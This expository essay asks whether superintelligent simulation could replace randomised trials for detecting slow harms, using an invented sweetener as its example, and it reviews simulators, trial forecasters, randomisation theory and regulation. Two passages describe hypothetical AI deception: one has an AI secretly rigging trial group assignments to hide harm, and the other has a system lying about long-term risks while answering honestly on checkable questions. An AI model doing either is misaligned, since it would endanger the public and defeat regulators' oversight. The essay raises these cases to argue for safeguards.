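### The diabetes simulator

The best-known success is a simulator of type 1 diabetes from the universities of Virginia and Padova. People with this disease make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they have to inject it or wear a pump. Engineers wanted to connect the pump to a glucose sensor and let a program choose the doses. They would normally have tested such programs in animals first. In 2008 the FDA accepted tests in the simulator instead, and the first human trials of a program tested this way began the same year.

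The simulator keeps an account of the sugar in the blood, minute by minute:

change in blood glucose = glucose from food + glucose released by the liver − glucose used by the brain and other tissues − glucose lost in urine

Other equations describe how injected insulin reaches the blood, reduces the liver's output of glucose and increases the tissues' use of it. The simulator has 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children), each with different values for traits such as insulin sensitivity. A dosing program has to keep all 300 out of danger.

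The simulator worked because physiologists already understood the main flows of glucose and could measure them. They had given 204 healthy volunteers a meal containing labelled glucose and tracked it through the body for several hours. Its errors also show up quickly, since anyone can compare a predicted blood sugar level with a real one the same day. In 2013 the team revised the equations for low blood sugar.

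The simulator can therefore predict the results of dosing programs that nobody has tried. But those programs all deliver insulin, whose effects the equations already include. If an engineer added a new drug to the pump, the simulator would show no effect from it until someone wrote an equation for it.

A model of ageing kidneys might underestimate how fast they decline by 10%, but it would make that error for sweetener users and non-users alike, so much of it would cancel in the comparison. Nobody has measured the sweetener's own effect, and any error in the term for it would carry over in full to the result because that term applies only to users.

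### Virtual cells

Researchers could try to learn the missing term from experiments on cells. In a typical experiment, they raise or lower the activity of one gene and record how the activity of thousands of others changes. A "virtual cell" is a model trained on such data, and often on measurements of millions of undisturbed cells, to predict the results of experiments nobody has done.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with very crude alternatives. One test used leukaemia cells in which researchers had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The crude alternative just added up the two single effects:

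predicted activity with A and B = activity with A + activity with B − activity with neither

All seven models made substantially larger errors than this sum. A second test covered single genes that were not altered in the models' training data. None of the models tested consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a guess that every gene would have the average effect. Several models predicted nearly the same response whichever gene was altered.

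One approach, a linear model trained on the same kind of experiment in another type of cell, did consistently perform best. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues concluded that data on altered cells had helped, while data on undisturbed cells had added little. This fits the distinction between seeing and doing, although they used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines.

Later comparisons have been mixed. In *Systema*, simple averages did about as well as three established models across ten datasets. According to *VCBench* (2026), results disagree partly because a model's rank depends on the choice of score. A model can get the overall pattern of gene activity right and still be wrong about which genes a particular change affects. A recent review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out".

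The most demanding recent test is a competition described in Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026). Teams had to predict the effect of turning down each of 300 genes in several types of cell. No model had been trained on altered cells of these types, and teams received data only on the undisturbed cells. A score of 0 meant doing no better than predicting the average response every time, and 1 meant matching a repeat of the real experiment.

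Illumina, a maker of DNA sequencing machines, won with 0.44, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). Two independent researchers came second with 0.33. The best models now clearly beat the simple average, but the winner closed less than half the gap between that average and a repeat of the experiment. The median score in the earlier validation round was only 0.071, according to Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*. Their entry, which AI agents developed in a month under light human direction for about $7,700, scored 0.22 in the final and came 102nd of 807.

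The leading teams started from real experiments on the same genes in other cells and adjusted the results to fit the new cells. Public data covered 298 of the 300 genes in two other cell types. Even the third-placed team, which had a large foundation model, combined its output with such experiments. The adjustments were too small. When researchers altered the same gene in different types of cell, the real responses had a similarity of 0.55, but the top ten models in the validation round predicted a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89. An adviser to the Arc Institute said that the models did not yet add much to a real measurement in another cell line.

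It is hard to tell from these results how far a superintelligent system would get. The runners-up used only public data, which they cleaned carefully, so skill clearly helps. But Illumina (2026) credited its win to data from its Billion Cell Atlas, a very large collection of experiments on altered cells.

Even a virtual cell with a perfect score would predict only how a kidney cell responds soon after exposure to the sweetener. Whether that response leads to scarring fifteen years later depends on repair, blood flow, the immune system and much else that a single cell does not contain. A virtual cell could still be very useful for deciding which harms to look for.

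### Models of patients' histories

A third kind of program models whole lives, but only as medical records describe them. Delphi-2M, which Shmatko and colleagues published in 2025, works much as a language model does when it learns to predict the next word from the words before it. It learns to predict a person's next diagnosis, and when it will come, from earlier diagnoses, age, sex, weight, smoking and drinking. The researchers trained it on data from about 400,000 people in UK Biobank, and it covers more than 1,000 diseases. They then tested it on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark without retraining it.

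Given someone's medical history up to the age of 60, the model can generate possible histories for the next twenty years. When it does this for many people, the number who develop each disease is close to the real number. This is much more relevant to the sweetener question than a virtual cell is, because it covers kidney disease itself over the right length of time.

Delphi-2M has no input for medicines or sweeteners, though a later model could. The larger problem is that it learns associations, which its developers warn may not be causal. They also found that it had learned quirks of the data, such as differences between people whose diagnoses came from hospitals and those whose diagnoses came from elsewhere.

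Suppose a successor model were also trained on shopping records in the invented world B, where the sweetener is harmless but 60% of users carry a hidden trait that damages the kidneys. Asked to simulate 10,000 users, it would correctly produce about 600 cases. If someone then deleted the sweetener from those users' histories and reran the model, it would treat them as ordinary non-users and produce about 500. The true number would still be about 600, because these people would still carry the trait, so the simulation would wrongly suggest that avoiding the sweetener prevented 100 cases.

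In a survey of such models, Qazi and colleagues also write that simulated futures "may be realistic but wrong about treatment effects" (quoted in Koyun, 2026, *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*). The "digital twins" that some companies use in trials mostly avoid this problem by predicting only how patients would fare without the new treatment, as in prognostic adjustment.

### Do trial simulators use the drug at all?

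Programs that forecast trial results are meant to predict treatment effects. Koyun's paper tests whether their forecasts depend on the treatment at all. A program could forecast quite well while ignoring the treatment, for example by learning that trials in a certain disease usually show a modest benefit over placebo.

Koyun collected 9,996 comparisons between a treated group and a comparison group, from 7,207 completed Phase 2 and 3 trials in the American trial registry. The simulator learned from trials whose results appeared before 2023, then predicted later ones. Koyun also trained a second copy on the same trials with everything that identified the treatment removed. This "blind" copy still knew the disease, the outcome measured, who could join and whether the comparison was with a placebo. The score is:

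interventional skill = 1 − (squared error with the treatment shown / squared error with it hidden)

The main test used 878 comparisons with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient recovered. The table shows how much each program reduced squared error, as a share of the error from always predicting the average effect. A score of 0 means that knowing the treatment made no difference.

| Program | Treatment hidden | Treatment shown | Interventional skill |
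|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator trained on the registry | 30% | 21% | −0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, a large language model | 46% | 57% | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller one | 29% | 35% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model | 36% | 40% | 0.08 |

The registry simulator predicted trial results better without information on what each trial was testing. Koyun tried giving it the text in other ways and adding earlier trials of the same drug, but neither helped. Random variation in the trials does not explain its low score, since a perfect forecaster could still have scored above 0.8.

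Claude Sonnet 5's predictions did depend on the drug information. When Koyun swapped the treated and comparison groups, the prediction changed sign in 86% of cases. When Koyun replaced the real treatment with an unrelated one, such as a hay fever tablet in a trial for heart or metabolic disease, the predictions became worse than with no drug named. The score of 0.20 probably understates how much the model has learned about drugs, because even the blind version of a trial's description contains clues to the treatment. Claude Haiku 4.5 could name the type of drug from that version alone 45% of the time.

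However, the Claude models may have read the results of these trials during training. Koyun could check this only for Llama, using 217 comparisons from trials that finished after its training data ended. Llama's skill on those comparisons was 0.01, with an interval of −0.10 to 0.12, which is too wide to show whether memory explains the earlier score. Claude Sonnet 5 was also overconfident. The ranges it gave as 90% certain contained the true result only 70% of the time.

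A superintelligent system would presumably score much higher. But few trials last fifteen years, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that the system could predict a compound's effects that far out. The same limit applies to emulations.

### Five forecasts out of six

The best way to prevent a forecast from relying on memory of the result is to make it before anyone knows the result. *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a Danish company, BioinvestGPT, that did this. In July 2026 the company gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials. By October six of the trials had reported results, and Reuters counted five of the forecasts as correct.

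| Treatment | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| del-desiran, for a muscle disease | no significant benefit | failed |
| Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine | success | succeeded |
| Wainua, for a heart disease | weak benefit | failed |
| ziltivekimab, for heart disease | failure | failed |
| Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine | success | succeeded |
| pelacarsen, for heart disease | success | failed |

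Five out of six could be luck, since someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 11% of the time. If ten companies tossed coins, there would be a 69% chance that at least one of them did that well. Four of the six trials failed, so predicting failure every time would have got four right. The data are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 36% to over 99%.

The scoring was also generous. BioWorld reported that the Wainua trial, with 1,432 patients, missed its main endpoint. A forecast of "weak benefit" could have counted as correct even if the trial had narrowly succeeded.

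The miss is the most informative of the six. Pelacarsen lowers lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood whose level depends mostly on a person's genes. European Biotechnology's *Novartis’ Lp(a) drug misses Phase 3 endpoint* says that the trial, in 8,323 patients, was meant to settle a question that genetic and epidemiological data could not. The drug lowered the particle's level but did not prevent heart attacks or strokes. BioinvestGPT's co-founder told Reuters that "we got the mechanism wrong" because the simulation had left out inherited differences in the particle's size. That explanation may or may not be right, but the company came up with it only after the trial had failed.

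Andy Plump, head of research at the drug company Takeda, told Reuters that AI was not close to making definitive predictions. He has a stake, because BioinvestGPT had forecast that Takeda's drug zasocitinib would fail in two bowel diseases. Those results, and two from lupus trials of a Biogen drug, were due by the end of 2026, but four more cases would help only a little in judging such forecasts.

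Yesil Science's *AI accurately predicted a major heart drug trial* (2026) describes an apparently more precise forecast, from a simulated trial of evolocumab, a drug that lowers LDL cholesterol. The simulation gave a hazard ratio of 0.78, and the real trial, *Evolocumab in Patients without a Previous Myocardial Infarction or Stroke*, found 0.75. The developers say they finalized the model beforehand, but they published the forecast in August 2026, nine months after the trial's result. An earlier large trial of the same drug, in patients who already had heart disease, had also found a ratio of 0.80 for a similar outcome, so anyone who copied that number would have come almost as close. Yesil Science notes that the model cannot predict side effects that have no precedent in its data.

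The Mayo Clinic did better still, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mayo Clinic tests AI to predict drug efficacy for heart failure*. Its researchers used the records of nearly 60,000 patients with heart failure to simulate 226 trials of 17 drugs, and correctly predicted the efficacy of all 17. Luck can't explain that, but the trials were already complete. The clinic wants to use the method to find new uses for existing drugs, but a new sweetener would have no records of people who had already taken it.

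### Long-term toxicity without the two-year rat

People who test drug safety have the most practical experience of replacing a slow test with a prediction. Drug companies traditionally look for cancer risk by dosing rats for two years. In 2022 the international body that sets common standards for drug testing revised its guideline so that a company can sometimes skip this study. To do so, the company has to make its case from other evidence, such as the biology of the drug's target, tests for DNA damage or hormonal effects, and the tissues of rats treated for six months.

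Sistare and colleagues tested an early form of this idea in 2011 on 182 drugs. They looked for three warning signs: suspicious tissue changes in the shorter rat studies, hormonal disturbance and damage to genes. Of the 66 drugs that caused tumours in the two-year study, 52 showed at least one sign. Of the 76 drugs with no signs, 62 caused no tumours. The other 14 did, but the researchers doubted that those tumours had much relevance to people.

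This can save well over a year and spare many rats. But the method predicts the result of a rat study, and rats are an imperfect guide to people. In the 1970s, studies found that the sweetener saccharin gave male rats bladder tumours. Toxicologists eventually worked out that the tumours were caused by deposits in the urine that people don't form, and in 2000 the US government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens. A superintelligent system might have worked out that mechanism, and designed the experiments to confirm it, many years sooner. This is one of the better reasons to expect simulation and theory to speed up toxicology.

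Computers already predict some quick kinds of harm well. In 2018 Luechtefeld and colleagues compared chemicals with similar ones that laboratories had already tested, and reported 80–95% accuracy (averaged over harmful and harmless chemicals) for nine hazards, such as skin allergy and eye irritation. In 2025 the FDA announced a plan to replace some animal testing with methods that include computer models and organ chips. Laboratories can test for the nine hazards in days or weeks, so a model has thousands of examples to learn from, but it would have very few for late harm in people.

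### Unmeasured bodies and growing errors

A superintelligent system might try to simulate the body from its chemistry upwards instead of learning from examples, but it would first need to know what is in the body. For example, some people's gut bacteria turn the sweetener cyclamate into cyclohexylamine, which damages the testes of rats at high doses, while most people's bacteria produce hardly any. A simulation without the right bacteria would miss this. The system could ask researchers to measure gut bacteria in thousands of volunteers, but it would have to know that the bacteria mattered, and no scan can record everything in a living person.

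Even very good measurements may not be enough, because small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give the example of weather simulations, which after about ten days are less accurate than quoting the usual weather for the place and date. If the error in a simulation doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only about ten days, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Heninger and Johnson argue that some of the uncertainty comes from the motion of atoms, so no amount of intelligence could remove it.

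They focus mainly on the brain, and nobody has shown that a kidney's decline over twenty years is chaotic. But the decline depends partly on infections and other future events, and it seems very unlikely that any system could forecast those for one individual.

Chaos is a weaker objection to simulating a trial than to simulating a patient, because a regulator doesn't need to know which people will fall ill, only how many. Nobody can predict a single coin toss, but 10,000 tosses will almost always give between 4,900 and 5,100 heads. Similarly, if each of 10,000 sweetener users has a 6% risk of kidney disease, 600 will develop it, give or take 46. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of relatively simple chaotic systems can be predictable when the details are not, and that a superintelligence might be better than people at predicting them.

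In some chaotic systems, though, the averages themselves change unpredictably, or the system can settle into one of several different patterns depending on how it starts. A kidney might behave like this if it either repaired the sweetener's damage or developed self-sustaining scarring. Suppose the sweetener causes this scarring in 1% of users but the model puts the figure at 2%, so it predicts a risk of 7% instead of 6%. Simulating a billion patients would remove the effect of chance from that prediction, but it would still be 7%.

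### How would anyone know that the simulation was right?

Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right, and the builders of the diabetes simulator found out within hours. Researchers can check a model of twenty-year effects without a long wait only by testing it on older compounds with established late effects, as mentioned earlier. If the model predicts quick effects correctly, that is some evidence that its chemistry is sound, but it could still be wrong about slow steps such as scarring and repair.

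Testing the model would require an uncomfortably large number of compounds with well-established late harms. If researchers found ten and the model caught all ten, it could still be missing up to 26% of such harms, by the usual 95% standard. To show that it misses fewer than 5%, it would have to catch 59 in a row. The known examples are also unlikely to be typical, since researchers have mostly established late harms that were large or strange, as with DES. A model that catches those might still miss a rise in disease risk from 5% to 6%.

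A fair test would also need outcomes that are absent from the system's training data. The medical literature already describes what DES did, so a correct answer from a system trained on all of it would not show that the system can predict such effects. Researchers could train a separate copy only on documents from before 1966 and ask it about DES, though that copy would also lack most of modern biology. Or they could record the system's forecasts for compounds that have just come into use and check them as the years pass.

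## Whether an ideal reasoner would still randomise, and who would accept its answer

A randomised trial is still the most trusted test of a new compound, however well a simulation forecasts the effects of older ones. In a trial of the sweetener, a coin toss would decide which volunteers got it, and researchers would disguise the drinks so that neither the volunteers nor their doctors knew who was getting the sweetener.

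Trials usually combine intervening, assigning by chance and hiding the assignment, but the three serve different purposes. A researcher who added the sweetener to one town's soft drinks and kept it out of the next town's would be intervening without randomising or hiding anything. Some statisticians have argued for decades that an ideal reasoner would never need to randomise.

### The argument against the coin

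Suppose an experimenter lists every possible assignment of volunteers to the two groups and estimates how useful each would be. If she then picks one at random, the expected value of her choice is an average:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here v₁ is the value of the first assignment and p₁ is the chance of picking it. An average cannot be higher than the highest number in it, so she would do at least as well by choosing the best assignment.

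Kasy gives a small example in *Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize* (2016). Four people would score about 0, 1, 2 and 3 on some measure without treatment, and the treatment adds 1 to each score. The experimenter treats two of them and compares the averages. The table shows the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between her estimate and the true effect.

| Who gets the treatment | Mean squared error |
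|---|---|
| 0 and 3, or 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 0 and 2, or 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 0 and 1, or 2 and 3 | 5 |

Choosing at random among all six assignments gives an average error of 2.7. Pairing similar people (0 with 1, and 2 with 3) and tossing a coin within each pair rules out the bottom row and gives 1.5. Using only the top row gives 1. The two assignments in that row are equally good, so tossing a coin between them does no harm. According to Icard's *Why Be Random?*, choosing by chance is rational on the usual Bayesian view only in a tie like this.

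Yudkowsky made a similar argument about computer programs in *Worse Than Random* (2008). He imagines a lock with 160,000 combinations. Repeating the same wrong combination will never open it, while guessing at random takes 160,000 tries on average and trying the combinations in order takes about 80,000. He concludes that randomness helps only when the alternative is worse than random, and that anyone who can see why the alternative is worse can usually find something better than guessing.

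The physicist E. T. Jaynes made this a general principle, which Yudkowsky quotes in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*: for any randomised method there is a better one without randomness, but it takes more thought. A superintelligent system could easily do the extra thinking.

### The experiment is still necessary

Kasy's best design still gives the treatment to some people and withholds it from others. He says the experimenter needs a controlled trial, but not a randomised one.

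Only an intervention would distinguish the invented world A, where the sweetener is harmful, from world B, where a hidden trait causes the harm. Letting volunteers in a trial choose their own drinks would not work, because carriers of the trait would choose the sweetener again. The two worlds would give different results if somebody else assigned the drinks without regard to what the volunteers liked.

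The statistician Donald Rubin worked out what such a decision requires. *Role of Randomization in Bayesian Analysis* (Ghosh, 2005) explains that Rubin calls an assignment "ignorable" if it depends only on facts that the researchers have recorded. A coin toss always qualifies. A fixed rule can qualify too, but the researchers may then have to adjust for the facts it uses. Even a rule that seems arbitrary, such as giving the sweetener to everyone whose surname begins with A to M, may need this adjustment, because surnames are related to ancestry, and ancestry is related to kidney disease.

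Doing without the coin might save some volunteers, but it would not shorten the ten-year wait for the first extra cases.

### What a coin toss does and does not secure

The philosopher John Worrall argued in 2002 that randomisation makes the two groups in a trial alike only on average, although many doctors believe it makes them alike in every respect, known and unknown. Researchers often run a trial just once, and in a single trial chance may put more people with some hidden trait into one group without anyone noticing.

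This is a serious worry in small trials. If half of all people carry a trait, the share of carriers in two random groups of ten will typically differ by about 22 percentage points. With 10,000 people in each group, the typical difference is 0.7 points. Even if the trait gave carriers a 10% risk of kidney disease, as in world B, that difference would shift the result by 0.07 points, compared with the sweetener's effect of 1 point.

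Martinez and Teira (2024), in *Why Experimental Balance Is Still a Reason to Randomize*, reply that a valid trial does not need identical groups. Following Ronald Fisher and the statistician Stephen Senn, they argue that random assignment lets researchers calculate how large a difference chance could produce, and that the margin of error already includes that difference. They compare two trials of the same treatments. The 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.23 when each patient takes both treatments in turn, and from 0.02 to 0.74 when each patient takes only one. Both results are valid, but the second is much less precise.

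Randomising does not require researchers to ignore what they already know. Kasy's pairs and prognostic adjustment both use prior knowledge. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright complained in 2018 that a preference for randomised trials means refusing to use such knowledge, which holds back science. Deaton (2019) also denies that a randomised trial, where one is possible, always does better than an observational study. He is surely right if the choice is between a three-year trial of the sweetener and a good natural experiment with thirty years of records.

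### Wrong beliefs and sceptical audiences

Kasy assumes in his calculation that the experimenter knows roughly what affects the outcome. If a superintelligent system balanced the groups perfectly on age, weight and 5,000 other things, but was wrong about which of them mattered, the groups could still differ in something important. Kasy finds the same ranking of designs when he changes how the scores affect the outcome, but he accepts that one could invent a case that reverses part of the ranking. *The Power of Noise*, a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that randomising can help when nobody knows what kinds of situation to expect.

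Other people's beliefs matter too. *Randomization in a Bayesian Perspective* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) quotes L. J. Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, who noticed that a naive use of the theory makes randomisation worthless. Savage thought this conclusion was wrong. He suspected that randomisation is needed because of "the imperfection of actual people" and because an investigation usually concerns more than one person. Kadane and Seidenfeld therefore distinguish between experiments to learn and experiments to prove. According to Ghosh, they would not randomise if only one decision-maker mattered, but they value randomisation for convincing others.

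Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, turn this idea into a formula. The experimenter picks the design that maximises:

λ × (expected result by her own beliefs) + (1 − λ) × (expected result by the beliefs of her harshest critic)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 1, she cares only about her own beliefs, and some fixed assignment is always at least as good as a random one. If she gives any weight to the critics and the trial is large enough, she should randomise. Banerjee and colleagues assume that for any fixed assignment, some critic will think it leaves out the comparison that matters, however many participants the trial has. With random assignment, every critic can expect a decision that falls short of the best possible one by at most 1/√N, where N is the number of participants.

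This guarantee is weak for small effects. With 10,000 participants, it allows a loss of one percentage point, which is as large as the sweetener's whole effect. But the guarantee covers the worst case and holds whatever anyone believes, and a well-planned trial would normally do much better.

Kasy reaches a different conclusion from Banerjee and colleagues partly because they make different assumptions about when the critic speaks. Kasy considers a critic who sees the assignment before responding. A determined critic can then find fault with any list, so randomising is pointless. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, the critic's beliefs are fixed before the draw. This is closer to how drug trials work, since companies usually discuss the protocol with regulators before a large trial starts. Banerjee and colleagues add that the critic can represent the experimenter's self-doubt, so a superintelligent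 system that was unsure of its model might sensibly randomise even if it had nobody to convince.

### Hiding the assignment from people, and from the AI

Worrall thinks that hiding the assignment does most to prevent bias, and that randomising is just one way to hide it. Senn (1994), in *Fisher's Game with the Devil*, argues that hiding the assignment does not work properly unless the assignment is random.

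Senn imagines a trial in which one asthma patient is treated eight times, four with a drug and four with a placebo. The doctor who records the results wants the drug to look good. If the experimenter announces that she will toss a coin to choose between two sequences, the doctor can invent readings that fit one of them perfectly, and has a 50% chance of picking the right one. If she draws at random from all 70 possible sequences, that chance falls to 1 in 70.

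A superintelligent system could perhaps invent a fixed rule that no doctor could guess. But Senn thinks patients should be able to read the protocol, so nothing in it should have to stay secret. Outsiders also could not inspect a secret rule in advance.

His other argument for random assignment is that it assures other scientists that the experimenter did not use private knowledge to improve the result. The argument becomes much stronger if an AI runs the trial, because an AI that could predict who would develop kidney disease would have a great deal of private knowledge.

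Suppose the AI divides 20,000 volunteers into two equal groups. Without the sweetener, each group would have 500 cases in 20 years, and the sweetener adds 100 to the group that gets it. Before the trial starts, the AI swaps 50 future patients in the sweetener group for 50 people in the other group who will stay healthy. Both groups then have about 550 cases, so the sweetener looks harmless. The AI has moved only 100 people out of 20,000, and could easily have kept the groups balanced on everything the researchers can measure.

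Even a partly random assignment could be risky. Banerjee and colleagues suggest drawing up to 100 random assignments and choosing the one with the best-balanced groups. This is a sensible compromise if people trust whoever chooses. But an AI that could foresee every case could choose the one of the 100 that made the sweetener look safest, which would typically hide about three quarters of the harm.

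As the system gets better at prediction, it has less need to randomise for its own purposes, but everyone else has more need for it to do so. A practical solution would be to let the AI sort the volunteers into similar pairs and use a public lottery to decide who in each pair gets the sweetener.

### Acting on an answer that nobody can check

Suppose a superintelligent system predicts on the first day that the sweetener will raise the 20-year risk of kidney disease from 5% to 6%. The prediction is right, but the argument for it has a million steps that no human can follow. A regulator cannot tell that the prediction is right, but she can look at how often the system has been right before.

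Suppose one new additive in 50 causes a late harm of this kind, and the system has flagged 90% of harmful compounds and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 additives, it would flag 18 of the 20 harmful ones and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. A flagged additive would therefore have a 27% chance of being harmful (18/67), and a cleared additive would have about a 0.2% chance.

What to do about a 27% chance depends on the alternatives. A regulator could reasonably keep the sweetener off the market until someone had studied it further, because people can use other sweeteners. A patient with weak kidneys could avoid it. But if the compound were a drug that prevented many deaths from heart failure, the same warning would be a poor reason to withdraw it. Doctors could keep prescribing it and test their patients' kidneys more often.

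As with simulations, these error rates would be very hard to measure, and they might not apply to a compound that works in a new way.

The regulator would be in a better position if the system named a mechanism that people could test. For example, it might predict that gut bacteria turn the sweetener into a substance that scars the kidneys. Laboratories could find out within weeks whether the bacteria do this, and whether the substance reaches the blood and damages kidney tissue. These tests could not confirm the 6% figure, but they could justify a warning. A claim that a compound is safe is much harder to check, because it requires every possible mechanism of harm to be absent or unimportant.

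A good record is also weaker evidence if the system might be deceptive. Such a system could answer honestly whenever people already knew the truth or would soon find out, and lie about a product whose harm would take twenty years to appear. No number of correct short-term predictions would rule this out. Asking a second AI would help only if it did not share the first one's aims or mistakes. The safest evidence would come from a trial that did not depend on trusting the system, in which a public lottery assigned the treatments and laboratories outside the system's control took the measurements.

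### What regulators have been asked to accept

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), worries more about regulators being too slow. He expects AI to produce many more drug candidates, and better ones, and thinks the present system would jam. He asks agencies to consider developing standards now for accepting AI simulation and analysis in place of some experiments, so that they can adopt these methods quickly "once they work". He lists six areas:

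| Area | What AI might do | Would it shorten the wait for a late effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Drug modelling | predict how the body absorbs and clears a drug, and how it responds | no |
| Toxicology | avoid the need to test in several animal species | no |
| Dose selection | reduce the number of doses that a trial has to test | no |
| Biomarkers | use large datasets to check that a biological measurement is meaningful | possibly |
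| Synthetic control arms | replace some of the untreated participants | no |
| Surrogate endpoints | develop early measurements that stand in for late outcomes | yes, if the surrogate is reliable |

Most of these would save work, animals or volunteers, but only the biomarkers and surrogate endpoints could produce an earlier answer about the sweetener. Synthetic control arms bring back confounding, because they compare treated volunteers with past patients or with a model's predictions.

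Amodei also wants agencies to avoid "excessive skepticism" and to consider faster, more flexible approval for treatments that work very well. His company would benefit if regulators accepted more evidence from AI, but asking them to set the standards in advance is reasonable whoever proposes it.

Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, a pharmaceutical scientist, take a more cautious view in *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, an August 2026 post from the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School. They were responding to an Anthropic model that was supposed to make drug design ten times faster, and they do not discuss Amodei's essay. They expect companies to press for shorter and smaller trials, and warn the FDA not to accept weaker evidence because discovery is faster.

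Epstein and Niazi propose that the FDA should state which uncertainty each major requirement is meant to resolve. It should accept a validated model or existing data if either can resolve that uncertainty, and insist on a randomised trial if nothing else can. For a biosimilar (a near copy of an existing biological drug), laboratory comparisons can make a new patient trial unnecessary. For an Alzheimer's drug with a target that nobody has validated in people, they say that no algorithm's confidence can replace a trial. The distinction is a good one, although Niazi develops biological drugs himself and so has an interest in the biosimilar example.

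They also want developers to test their models against what happened to real patients, not just against other models, and to show reviewers the training data, assumptions and known failures. For a 20-year effect, testing against real patients' outcomes is the hardest of these conditions to meet.

Amodei would probably accept most of this. The two pieces differ mainly in whether they give more weight to the risk of delaying a good drug or the risk of approving a bad one.

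### What current guidance allows

American and European regulators have already published a good deal on these methods. The table separates the documents they have adopted from the drafts they issued for comment. Even the adopted documents are mostly advice rather than law.

| Subject | Adopted | Issued as a draft |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | European Medicines Agency (EMA) paper on AI (2024); joint FDA and EMA principles (January 2026) | FDA guidance on AI in decisions about drugs (January 2025) |
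| Bayesian methods | FDA guidance for medical devices (2010) | FDA guidance for drugs (January 2026) |
| Control groups from outside the trial | international guideline on control groups (2000); EMA opinion on PROCOVA (2022) | FDA guidance on externally controlled trials (2023) |

The FDA's AI draft asks a company to state which question its model will help answer and how much the decision will depend on it. The more the decision depends on the model, and the worse the consequences of a mistake, the more evidence the company needs that the model is credible. A forecast that a drug will be harmless for twenty years, with no trial to support it, would presumably need the most evidence. The EMA prefers models that people can interpret, but may accept a "black box" if the company shows that interpretable models do not work well enough.

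Most Bayesian trials still assign patients at random, despite the argument against randomising. Bayesian methods let researchers combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. The FDA's 2026 draft deals largely with how to choose and justify the beliefs an analysis starts from, which is where Banerjee and colleagues' critics would object.

Regulators are most reluctant to let trials replace the control group. The 2000 guideline limits outside control groups mainly to cases where the treatment has a dramatic effect and the disease has a very predictable course. The sweetener's effect is small and late, so it fits these conditions poorly. PROCOVA, a form of prognostic adjustment, is easier to accept because it keeps a randomised control group. The FDA has proposed a pilot programme on AI in early-phase trials, but RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*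 reports that industry and academics want clearer aims.

Little of this applies directly to the sweetener, because it is a food additive. Under American rules, an additive is safe if there is "reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that its intended use is not harmful. Even if a superintelligent system knew that the sweetener was safe, it would still have to convince those scientists to meet that definition.

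## What new data would still have to be collected

A superintelligent system would need new measurements to convince those scientists. The type of measurements and the time needed to make them would depend on the compound. In the table, "estimate" marks a rough judgement.

| Kind of compound | What is missing | Fastest way to get it | Shortest plausible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close relative of known compounds | whether the body absorbs it and breaks it down in the same way | cell tests, then a few dozen volunteers | 6 months (estimate) |
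| New, with quick effects | how often the effects occur in people | a large randomised trial in ordinary care | 3 months in an emergency (actual, for a Covid treatment); otherwise about a year (estimate) |
| New, with late effects | early changes in the body, then cases of disease | a very large randomised trial with stored samples | for the sweetener, 5 years for a warning and 12 for extra cases (calculated from the invented figures) |
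| Old pollutant with poor exposure records | who took in how much, and when | traces in stored blood, teeth or bone, matched to health records | 1 to 3 years if samples survive (estimate); otherwise as long as for a new compound |

Even a new compound that closely resembles a well-studied one needs some testing in people. Methanol differs from the alcohol in wine by one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms, but the body turns it into formic acid, which can cause blindness. Blood and urine samples from volunteers on small doses would reveal most differences of this kind within weeks. If the samples showed none, the decades of records on the well-studied compound would become useful evidence about the new one.

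For an old pollutant, health records may already include the illnesses, and the missing data is on who was exposed. Children's teeth can provide some of it, because certain metals leave traces in the layers as the teeth grow. The AI could also estimate past exposure from factory logs, maps of water pipes and wind records, and check its estimates against old blood samples from a few hundred people.

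### Chips, animals and high doses

An organ chip is a small plastic device in which living human cells grow in channels of flowing fluid. *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology* reports a test of a liver chip on 27 drugs, including eight that had harmed people's livers after passing the usual animal tests. The test used 870 chips, according to *In vitro technology and ADMET research in traditional Chinese medicine*. The chip identified 80% of the harmful drugs, or 87% after a correction for proteins, and did not flag any safe drugs as harmful.

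That is a good result, but 27 drugs is a small sample. Even if half of them had been harmless, correctly clearing all 13 would still be compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 20%.

Similar chips exist for kidney cells, so researchers could test the sweetener on one. But *Organ-on-a-chip meets artificial intelligence in drug evaluation* notes that the liver cells in these devices usually lose function over time, although adding other cell types and keeping fluid flowing can help. Researchers could learn little about the sweetener's effects in year eleven from a chip that works for a month.

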